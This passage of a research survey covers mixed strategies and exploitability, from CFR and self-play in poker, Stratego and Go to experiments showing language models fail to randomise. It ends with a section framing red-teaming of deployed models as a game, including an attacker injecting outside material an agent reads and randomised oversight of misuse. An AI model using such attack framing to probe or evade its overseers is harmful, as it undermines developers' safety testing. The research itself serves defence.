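The tightness of this bound varies. Against trained agents in two small games, the learned opponents achieved 93% and 97% of the exact figure. In a simplified form of hold'em, against a strategy that always calls, the learned opponent achieved only 69% of the possible gain, while a search designed for poker achieved 99%. A learned opponent's failure to find a weakness is therefore limited evidence that there is none.

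The same experiments show that match results can understate how exploitable an agent is. One agent trained on Leduc poker lost 0.72 chips a game to a near-equilibrium program, but a best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 chips a game, slightly more than a best response to random play would win.

### How a program learns to bluff

In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If the bettor has the king with probability *k*, the player wins an average of 2 − 4*k* chips by calling, which equals −1 when *k* = 3/4. The bettor must therefore bet with the king three times as often as with the jack to make the player indifferent between calling and folding.

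In equilibrium, the second player always bets with the king after a check, and so must bluff with the jack exactly one time in three. A second player who never bluffs but otherwise plays the equilibrium can lose an extra 0.11 chips a hand, and one who always bluffs can lose an extra 0.22. The first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one third, as long as they bet with the king three times as often.

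Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving such games, finds these frequencies through repeated play. It keeps a running total of regret for every action in every information set. It weights each round's regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

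This table shows the first rounds for a first player with the jack, when both players start by choosing at random. It omits the weight, which is the same in every round for this decision.

| Round | Chance of bluffing | Average result of betting | Average result of checking | Total regret: betting | Total regret: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
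| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

In the first round the player's mix loses 0.875 chips on average, and betting would have lost 0.375 less. The player therefore always bluffs in the second round. But the opponent now always calls with a queen or king, so the bluff loses 2 chips where checking would have lost 1. This adds 1 to the regret for checking, and the chance of bluffing drops to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.625), or 37.5%.

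In counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the players' current strategies may keep fluctuating, but their average strategies approach an equilibrium, as they do for any two low-regret learners. *StratFormer* (2026) reports running CFR on Leduc poker for a million rounds, which brought exploitability below 0.000001, a precision far beyond any professional athlete's mix.

Faster versions of CFR could handle much larger games. According to Fan and Farina's *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of these versions let the program Cepheus solve two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. In 2017 the program Libratus beat champion players at the no-limit version. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus used aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level human play at the time.

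Nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a no-limit poker program is, and its wins against other programs are a poor substitute for that measurement. *Approximate exploitability* notes that a simple poker search could exploit a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition.

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, which shows that self-play can produce a winning strategy in a game with more than two players, but not that the strategy was close to equilibrium. In such games, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player a fixed result. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) also points out that the methods that scale to large games are not guaranteed to reach equilibrium. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested self-play methods in two simple multiplayer games and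 found that none could reliably secure an equal share in the worst case.

### Rock, paper, scissors and populations of opponents

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent trains only against the current version of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts by favouring rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. *GARIP* (2026) shows that plain gradient-based self-play spirals outward in this game and never settles. Chess and Go do not force such cycles, because both players see the whole position and neither needs to randomise.

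One remedy is to keep earlier agents as opponents. In the double oracle method, each new agent is a best response to an equilibrium mix of the agents so far. In rock-paper-scissors it works like this:

1. The population starts with an agent that always plays rock. The best response is paper.
2. In the small game between rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper. The best response is scissors.
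3. With all three agents in the population, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. No new agent can do better against this mix, so the method stops.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend this method to large games by training a neural network to approximate each best response. To play the final strategy, the system draws one agent from the population before each game and uses it throughout.

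DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of agents. Its main agents trained against current and earlier members of the league, while other agents trained to find their weaknesses.

Population methods can require a lot of compute, because every new member needs a complete training run and the population may have to grow very large. The guarantee also holds only for exact best responses, which a neural network only approximates.

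### Ordinary methods against game-theoretic ones

For about a decade, many researchers believed that hidden-information games required special methods. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief with the largest comparison of exploitability so far, over 7,000 training runs on five games. They compared four methods designed for games against three ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. The ordinary methods also reward randomness and limit the size of each change to the policy, which reduces cycling.

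None of the four game-theoretic methods outperformed the ordinary ones, and PSRO did especially badly. The table gives exploitability in two of the games, on a scale where 0 is equilibrium and 1 means a best response wins every game.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted CFR, 512 rounds | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Fictitious play, 512 rounds | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method | about 0.20 | about 0.14 |
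| PSRO, best tenth of settings | 0.75 or less | 0.79 or less |
| PSRO, median | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In both games, players cannot see where the opponent has placed pieces. The first two methods calculate a strategy for every information set, while the other two train neural networks for 10 million steps. The policy-gradient figures come from tests against learned opponents, so the true values may be higher. These figures also cover a single well-chosen configuration, whereas the PSRO rows cover 50.

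An exploitability of 0.20 means that a perfect opponent, playing each side equally often, would win about 60% of games instead of 50%. In the penalty data, neither side could gain more than about half a goal per hundred kicks by changing strategy, but the penalty game has only two or three actions, while Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 million information sets. The trained networks are much harder to exploit than a predictable player but still well short of equilibrium.

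Ordinary methods may have looked unsuitable because researchers set the reward for randomness too low. The values that worked best, between 0.05 and 0.2, were larger than the defaults in widely used software, which range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of the five games are rather similar, that they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and that preliminary experiments suggested every method would keep improving with more training.

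Tuning matters even in Kuhn poker. *GARIP* reports that, with default settings, exploitability was 0.076 for its own method, 0.30 for the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent. Random play scores 0.46 if one averages the two players' possible gains, or 0.92 if one adds them, so magnetic mirror descent was more than half as exploitable as random play on either scale.

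Newer work has reduced exploitability further. Fan and Farina found that mixing makes learning harder because an agent in equilibrium keeps randomising, and its later random choices obscure whether an earlier action was good. Their method averages over the possible later choices instead of relying only on those the agent made. In three games with more than 20 million information sets, it reduced exact exploitability by over 15% compared with well-tuned alternatives. They have no proof that it converges when it uses neural networks.

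Agents can also stop mixing before they find the right proportions. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) changed rock-paper-scissors so that agents had to walk across a grid to make each choice, and forfeited if they failed to arrive. Some agents received a reward for randomness that faded over time. By the time they had learned to avoid forfeiting, the reward was too weak to make them explore, and they settled near a pure strategy. Agents that were instead pulled towards a running average of their own past networks kept moving close to the equilibrium.

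Training data can also change the result. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) saved time by starting practice games from positions that skilled players had reached. But this changes how likely each hidden card is. For example, if practice hands in Kuhn poker began too often with a bet from a king, an agent would learn to fold queens that it should sometimes call with. Telling the agent which kind of start it faced greatly reduced the problem.

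### Stratego champions

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the largest online Stratego platform. The company said the program's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit.

The match record did not establish this. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had left the platform by then, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. The opponents therefore had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked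 players it met.

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

Ataraxos learned by self-play with an ordinary policy-gradient method. Sokota and colleagues gradually reduced both the size of its updates and the reward for randomness. When they reduced the reward too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then became too predictable to learn much more and was often easy to exploit. The finished program still varies its play. For example, it surrounds its flag with bombs in about two thirds of its arrangements and leaves it less protected in the rest.

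The match was a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's online games. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. He came closer in Barrage, a faster version in which each player has eight pieces, losing one 50-game series by 26 wins to 21 and another by 31 to 14. But even a top player can try only a few ideas in so few games, far fewer than the millions a trained opponent can try. Sokota and colleagues' results therefore show that Ataraxos is stronger than the best humans, but they do not show how far it is from equilibrium.

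The same limitation applies to a newer result in Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month online trial.

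### Superhuman Go programs that lose

The history of computer Go shows how much human opponents can miss. Go needs no mixing, because both players see the whole board and take turns. Every position has at least one best move, so a player can be completely predictable and still unexploitable. Self-play also has better theoretical support here. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games without hidden information.

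In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The opponents won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes rather than by playing Go well in general. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

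Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **Practice on the problem positions.** The repaired program never lost to the original trained opponent. After further training, which used 8% as much computing as the repair, that opponent won 92% of games.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program beat nearly all the earlier opponents. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing, won 81% of games, although it did worse when the program had more time to search.
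- **A different type of neural network.** This program had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions will not punish a mistake that both sides make. They reached this explanation by elimination, after ruling out the type of network, and did not test it directly.

These results do not mean that the Go programs are weak. *Approximate exploitability* points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. In such games, the amount of training needed to find a winning opponent is more informative. By that measure the repairs helped somewhat, but beating the repaired programs still took far less training than the programs themselves did.

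The convergence theorem does not guarantee that a real program will converge, because a neural network is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible positions and has to generalise to the rest. An agent that must mix its actions also has to find the right probabilities.

### One developer on both sides

In self-play, the two sides don't tell each other their plans or agree on a mixed strategy, but the developer coordinates almost everything about how they find one. The developer chooses the learning method for both sides, the size of their updates and when they stop training. In Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, all three ordinary methods trained a single network to play both sides. In Fan and Farina's method, a second network receives all the hidden information during training and helps evaluate each side's actions.

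Convergence guarantees for independent learners usually still assume that the players share a method. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) makes this assumption even though it excludes communication and shared randomness. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) also makes it, for games that are not zero-sum and in which players cannot see one another's actions or rewards.

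*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) proves a bound on how much experience agents need in two-player zero-sum games with many stages. The bound grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 256.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this hidden coordination matters less once training is over. A strategy with low exploitability is safe against any opponent, including those not seen in training. Ataraxos, for example, learned only by playing itself and then beat human players.

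In cooperative games, agents that train together can develop conventions that other agents don't share. To test for this, researchers train several groups of agents from different random seeds and compare how well each agent plays with its training partners and with agents from other groups. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) extends the test to agents from different implementations of the same algorithm.

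The closest equivalent in zero-sum games is a match between programs that learned separately. Rudolph and colleagues matched agents trained by the three ordinary methods against each other, and the results were roughly even. Fan and Farina's poker agent played a million hands against Slumbot, a program that another developer built with CFR. It won an average of 0.033 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet), with an uncertainty of 0.019, which is small next to the 0.75 a player loses by always folding.

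Close results between separately trained agents are weak evidence that they have all come near equilibrium. Agents near equilibrium should get close results, but so can two evenly matched programs that both have weaknesses neither exploits. Only measuring exploitability can rule out such weaknesses, and no-limit poker is too large for an exact measurement.

These agents had also finished learning before they played each other. Agents from rival developers that keep learning while they compete are a harder case, because low regret then guarantees only that their average play is close to equilibrium. Published experiments on such pairs seem to be rare.

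## Language models asked to randomise

A trained poker agent calculates a probability for each action, and ordinary software then uses those probabilities to draw an action at random. A language model writes its choice in its reply, which it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it has just calculated. Such a model could work out the wrong mix, or work out the right mix but choose actions in different proportions.

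*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests these two steps separately on six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial but among their makers' smaller models, so the strongest current systems might behave differently.

### Raising the prize

For the choice of mix, Foster used Goeree and Holt's game, in which raising the row player's prize for top-left should change only the column player's mix. Each model played both roles many times, starting a fresh conversation for each decision. The prompt gave the actions neutral letters and did not mention randomising. The top-left prize was two, four or eight times the base prize, and at eight times the payoffs had the same proportions as in the 320-cent game. These are the choices at that prize when the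 models reasoned before answering:

| | Row player chooses top | Column player chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 46.9% |

The row players' choices closely resemble those of Goeree and Holt's human subjects, 96% of whom chose top. Some models' training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. At a base prize of $100, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 27% of its row replies in this version of the game.

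Choosing top pays more on average whenever the column player goes left more than one time in eight, and four of the six models went left that often. Gemini's choices in the two roles were inconsistent, however. As the row player, it usually judged that the column player would go left often enough for top to pay more. As the column player, it expected the row player to chase the large prize, and always went right. If two copies of Gemini played each other, the row player would nearly always earn the base prize, when choosing bottom would have earned twice as much.

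Foster also read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. All of them worked on the equilibrium mix, and 45 gave the correct one. Every reply then gave a reason for choosing a single action, for example that it had the larger equilibrium probability or raised the two players' joint earnings. One Gemma reply described its equilibrium strategy as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose top.

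This does not reduce the model's expected payoff in a single game against an equilibrium opponent, but it does when the opponent can predict which action the model will pick.

### How a 50% share can hide predictable choices

When the top-left prize is twice the base prize, both players should choose each action half the time. Gemma, as the row player, chose top in exactly 50% of its replies, but that share depended entirely on the order in which the prompt listed the two actions.

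| Prompt | Gemma chooses top |
|---|---|
| Top listed first | 100% |
| Top listed second | 0% |
| All prompts together | 50% |

Gemma picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time. Foster listed "top" first in half of the prompts, so the models chose it about half the time overall. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted nearly every choice. Averages over many penalty takers can hide predictable individuals in the same way.

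At this prize, the overall share would have been close to one half whatever the models did. Swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged, so each prompt had an identical counterpart in which "top" and "bottom" had switched places. Only the choices within each version of the prompt can show whether a model mixes.

### Following stated probabilities

The other task had no opponent. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. After reasoning, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely letter when the two probabilities differed. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840. A perfect randomiser would have chosen it about 17% of the time.

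The models' average errors were between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A model that always chose the likelier letter, but split its choices evenly in the 50:50 case, would have an average error of 15.4 points. The errors therefore come almost entirely from always choosing the likelier letter and from favouring one letter when the probabilities were equal.

Reasoning raised Qwen's error from 9.1 points to 18.4. Raising the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens, did not bring any of the open-weight models to the stated probabilities either.

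Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight earlier models. When told to answer "1" with 49% probability, the models answered "0" almost every time. This one-point difference outweighed even strong preferences for particular words. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon" when told to choose each with 50% probability, but stopped choosing "sun" when its requested probability fell to 49%.

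Yang and Zhang also gave five models a zero-sum version of matching pennies. The player trying to match had $1.50 at stake when choosing heads and $1.00 when choosing tails, so that player should choose heads 40% of the time. The models worked out the correct mix but did not play it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always chose the action with the higher probability in that mix, while the other three followed no clear rule.

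The models were less likely to look for a mix when a similar game was presented as a business decision. A start-up had to choose between a luxury and an affordable product. It would earn $10 million from luxury or $15 million from affordable if a hostile rival chose the other type, and nothing if their choices matched. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees an average of $6 million. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the affordable product and copy it, so it chose luxury. A rival who thought one step further would also choose luxury, and the start-up would earn nothing.

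### Knowing the mix without following it

Models can describe a distribution much better than they can sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked for the distribution itself.

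The error is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target distribution. Across five tasks, it averaged 0.52 for plain sampling and 0.03 for description.

A higher temperature does not help because the gaps between the model's scores for the possible answers are too large. On some tasks the top answer led the runner-up by more than 14 units on a natural-log scale, or odds of over a million to one. Temperature divides this gap, so turning a gap of 14 into 70:30 odds would require a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

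Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to post-training, the stages that turn a general text predictor into an assistant. In the open model OLMo-2, the sampling error was 0.24 before post-training and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over its three stages. Further training on text without instructions did not make a Qwen model worse at sampling. Rewards for single answers may encourage a model to repeat the best one, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the error also rose in a Mistral model whose post-training is publicly described as using no human-feedback rewards. These before-and-after comparisons covered only small models.

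*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) looks for causes inside the models. It mainly studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When asked for an immediate answer, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated, while one with 8 billion usually defected.

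In the 8-billion-parameter model, the calculation favoured defecting for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, before the last layer lowered it to 39%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could move this probability anywhere from 0% to about 93% by fixing the value of one component of the calculation at one layer.

This is good evidence of what causes one kind of non-equilibrium play, but it doesn't explain why the models fail to mix. The late swing depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and a related intervention gave no control over play in matching pennies. Of 48 neutrally worded games, 12 had only a mixed equilibrium, and no model came close to it in any of those 12.

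### Alternating and filling quotas

Foster tested whether models switch too often, as people do, by having each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its earlier choices. At 50:50, five models now chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, where independent choices would produce a switch half the time. Nemotron switched only 41% of the time and still favoured one letter.

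Gauriot and colleagues estimate that male tennis professionals who serve equally to both sides switch direction far less often, after about 58% of serves. In the tennis example, a receiver could win about nine extra points in a hundred against a server who switched 90% of the time, compared with about two against the professionals.

The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences at 50:50 contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent choices would produce that split in only about 12. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. An opponent who kept count could often predict the last few choices. Some of Palacios-Huerta and Volij's footballers showed a milder version of this, with card totals closer to the minimax shares than chance would usually produce. When the probabilities were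 unequal, the other four models still chose the likelier letter nearly every time, rather than in proportion to its probability.

The same compensation can happen within a single reply. When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for two answers, each with a 49% chance of being "1", it almost always gave "0" and then "1".

A player who alternates can lose every round, even though alternating produces the right proportions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of matching pennies, set to always pick the most likely token. For two of the larger models, both copies alternated in step, and one copy won every round. The losing copy was told its payoffs and could see the history, but never changed its pattern. Each copy chose heads exactly half the time, so a test of the proportions alone would have indicated perfect equilibrium play.

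### A random-number tool

Foster also offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, which they could use in any way or not at all. For example, a model can choose J with probability one third by choosing it whenever the number is below one third.

On the task with stated probabilities, all six models used the tool in more than 99% of decisions. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, roughly what perfect randomising would produce in samples of these sizes.

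The tool helped less in the game, where the models also had to choose the probabilities. The first three columns below are for the row player at the highest prize.

| | Used the tool | Top, without tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, without tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
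| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 100% | 99% | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 99% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92% | 97% | 53% | 56% | 14% |

Foster estimated the opponent's gain by finding the opponent's best action on half of the replies to each prompt and testing that action on the other half. The gain is a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. With the tool, an opponent could still gain 4% to 14% against four of the models.

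Haiku and Luna showed no detectable gain, but the evidence for no gain is weaker for Luna. Luna's estimated gain is almost the same as Qwen's, which was detectable partly because Qwen gave four times as many replies.

Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prize was lowest, but in only 7% at the two higher prizes, where it usually reasoned its way to a single action. Nemotron used the tool almost every time but with the wrong probabilities. As the column player at the highest prize, it chose left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

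In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had two models play a game in which each had seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and used each horse once. In every round, the faster horse won a point. Before each choice, the system privately suggested a random horse, so the models did not have to turn a number into an action. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because against an opponent who does so, each of a player's horses is equally likely to meet any opposing horse, and no order of play earns more points on average.

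Two weaker models largely ignored the suggestions, whatever the prompt said. Three stronger models followed them more when the prompt explained that random choice was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' habits, which is good play when an opponent is predictable. The comparison is rough because all five models date from 2025 or earlier and each pair played only ten tournaments.

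Where a user already knows the right mix, Foster recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the tool.

### Training models to mix

Training can also improve the sampling itself. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models of up to 27 billion parameters on requests for random numbers from known distributions. One method taught the model the correct probability of each possible next token, and the other gave it many examples drawn from the target distribution. Both typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution not seen in training, including a coin flip with a stated probability. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

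The training may not carry over to games. Baldelli and colleagues did not test their models against an opponent. They also turned off reasoning during training, whereas Foster's models often reasoned their way to a definite choice.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) addresses the other half of the problem, choosing the mix. The model receives a payoff table and writes a mixed strategy for each player. Its reward is higher when the pair of strategies is less exploitable. An ordinary program could then draw actions from those probabilities.

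### Copies share exploitable habits

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so the same prompt gives them almost exactly the same probabilities. Their answers can differ only because tokens are drawn at random, and they rarely differ when one answer has a probability of 99%. At the highest prize, pairs of row-player replies to the same prompt agreed 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% in equilibrium. With the tool, agreement fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but stayed at 98% for Gemma.

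An opponent who has studied one copy of a model knows something about every other copy, whereas a goalkeeper who has studied one penalty taker still knows little about the next. The model's opponent can also often pay for access and practise in private. For the commercial models without the tool, five replies to each prompt were enough for an opponent to find responses that gained 16% to 26%.

Only an opponent who knows the order of the actions can exploit a preference for the first-listed one. The row player's bias towards its own large prize appeared under every order and labelling, so it should carry over better to new situations and would be easier to exploit. Foster did not test whether these habits persist across deployments, or whether real opponents learn to exploit them.

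### Language models at poker

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had newer and larger models play poker-like games against each other. They wrote a program that generates two-player zero-sum betting games, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, though its lead over the next three was uncertain, and Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind them.

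Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. The frontier models therefore mostly avoided bad actions, but they did not necessarily randomise, because a completely predictable player can also break even against an equilibrium opponent.

The models usually did not randomise as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. An opponent who exploited this would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal against the strongest models and 0.13 against the weakest. The calculation assumes that the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, so an opponent who exploited several predictable moves together might gain more.

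One small game shows how little the tournament rewarded mixing. A player holding the queen faces a bet from an opponent who has either the king or the jack. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra worked out this equilibrium. But the other models hardly ever bluffed, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding its queens. Llama 3.3 always called with a queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against one.

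Each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and no information identifying their opponents, so no opponent could learn a model's tendencies.

Strong models can exploit such habits once they know them. In another experiment, Shadarevian and colleagues gave some models the complete strategy of a programmed opponent. In five games that the researchers could solve exactly, three frontier models did about as well as the best possible response. Two of the three also played without seeing the strategy and scored 71% and 81%, where 0% is the worst possible response and 100% is the best.

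The tournament's models had to choose directly from a list of legal actions, and Foster offered the random-number tool only to smaller models. Neither study therefore shows whether a model as strong as Astra would use the tool when it needs to randomise.

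## Attackers and defenders in red-teaming

The models in the poker tournament had no way to study their opponents, but someone who attacks a deployed language model can study it for as long as their resources allow. Red-teamers imitate such attackers by searching for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, so that its developer can fix the faults.

### The game next to a penalty kick

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as a game with two moves. The attacker writes a prompt, and the defender, the model under test, replies. A judge, usually another model, scores the exchange. The defender tries to get a high score, and the attacker tries to force a low one.

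| | Penalty kick | Attack on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | Almost simultaneous | The attacker writes, then the model replies |
| What the defender sees first | Very little of the shot | The whole prompt, but not the user's intentions |
| What the attacker can study | Film of the goalkeeper's past dives | The model's replies to practice prompts |
| Possible actions | Two or three directions | Any text |
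| Attempts | One | As many as the attacker can afford |
| Chance to adapt | Both players, before the next penalty | The attacker at any time, the model only when its developer updates it |
| Payoffs | One side's goal is the other's loss | Harm, and often helpfulness too |

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) let a trained attacker change one piece of outside material that the defender reads while working on a task. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and can test a limited number of attempts on the defender before submitting one. Sometimes it also sees the probability the defender assigned to each token.

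A model can read the prompt before it replies, so it lacks a goalkeeper's main reason to randomise, which is having to commit before the direction of the kick is clear. If the model can judge every prompt correctly, it can give the best reply to each one and gains nothing by being unpredictable.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on this order. It uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender can always refuse, and the paper assumes that a refusal never scores below zero, the line between safe and unsafe. The best reply scores at least as high as a refusal, so it is always safe.

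Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If some prompt reliably produced an unsafe reply, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only on average, so a defender could sometimes reply unsafely to a prompt if its other replies to it scored well enough.

Both theorems describe a defender that has already reached equilibrium. A model that refuses everything would also count as safe under both theorems, so the practical difficulty is telling harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar.

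### Who commits first

The attacker moves first within a single exchange, but the developer moves first over the life of a model, by training and releasing it before attackers probe it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the idea within a conversation, where the defender commits to each reply before the attacker writes the next prompt.

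In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by revealing the equilibrium mix, but can lose by revealing each action in advance. The tennis server who uses the 8/15 mix still wins 65% of points if the receiver knows the mix, but only about 54% if the server gives away each serve just before hitting it. A server who always serves in the same direction wins at most 58% if the receiver knows this.

A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt is like a tennis player who always serves in the same direction. An attacker can test prompts in private until one works, then use it knowing the result. If the model samples its replies at random, the attacker can learn how often a prompt works but not whether it will work next time.

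Randomising is more clearly useful when the defender must act before seeing where the attacker will strike. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game, a model that the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used to plan patrols. In such a game, the defender has too few resources to protect every target. The attacker knows how often the defender protects each target, but not which ones the defender is protecting at the moment.

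Suppose a developer can check only one of two services for misuse each day. Unnoticed misuse is worth 3 to the attacker on the first service and 1 on the second, and caught misuse is worth nothing. If the developer always checks the first service, the attacker can gain 1 by misusing the second. If the developer randomly checks the first service three days in four and the second otherwise, the attacker gains only 0.75 on average from misusing either.

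### Randomised defences and repeated attempts

Research on randomised defences began with image classifiers. The attacker makes a small change to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. The classifier sees the altered picture but not the original, so it remains uncertain even though it moves second.

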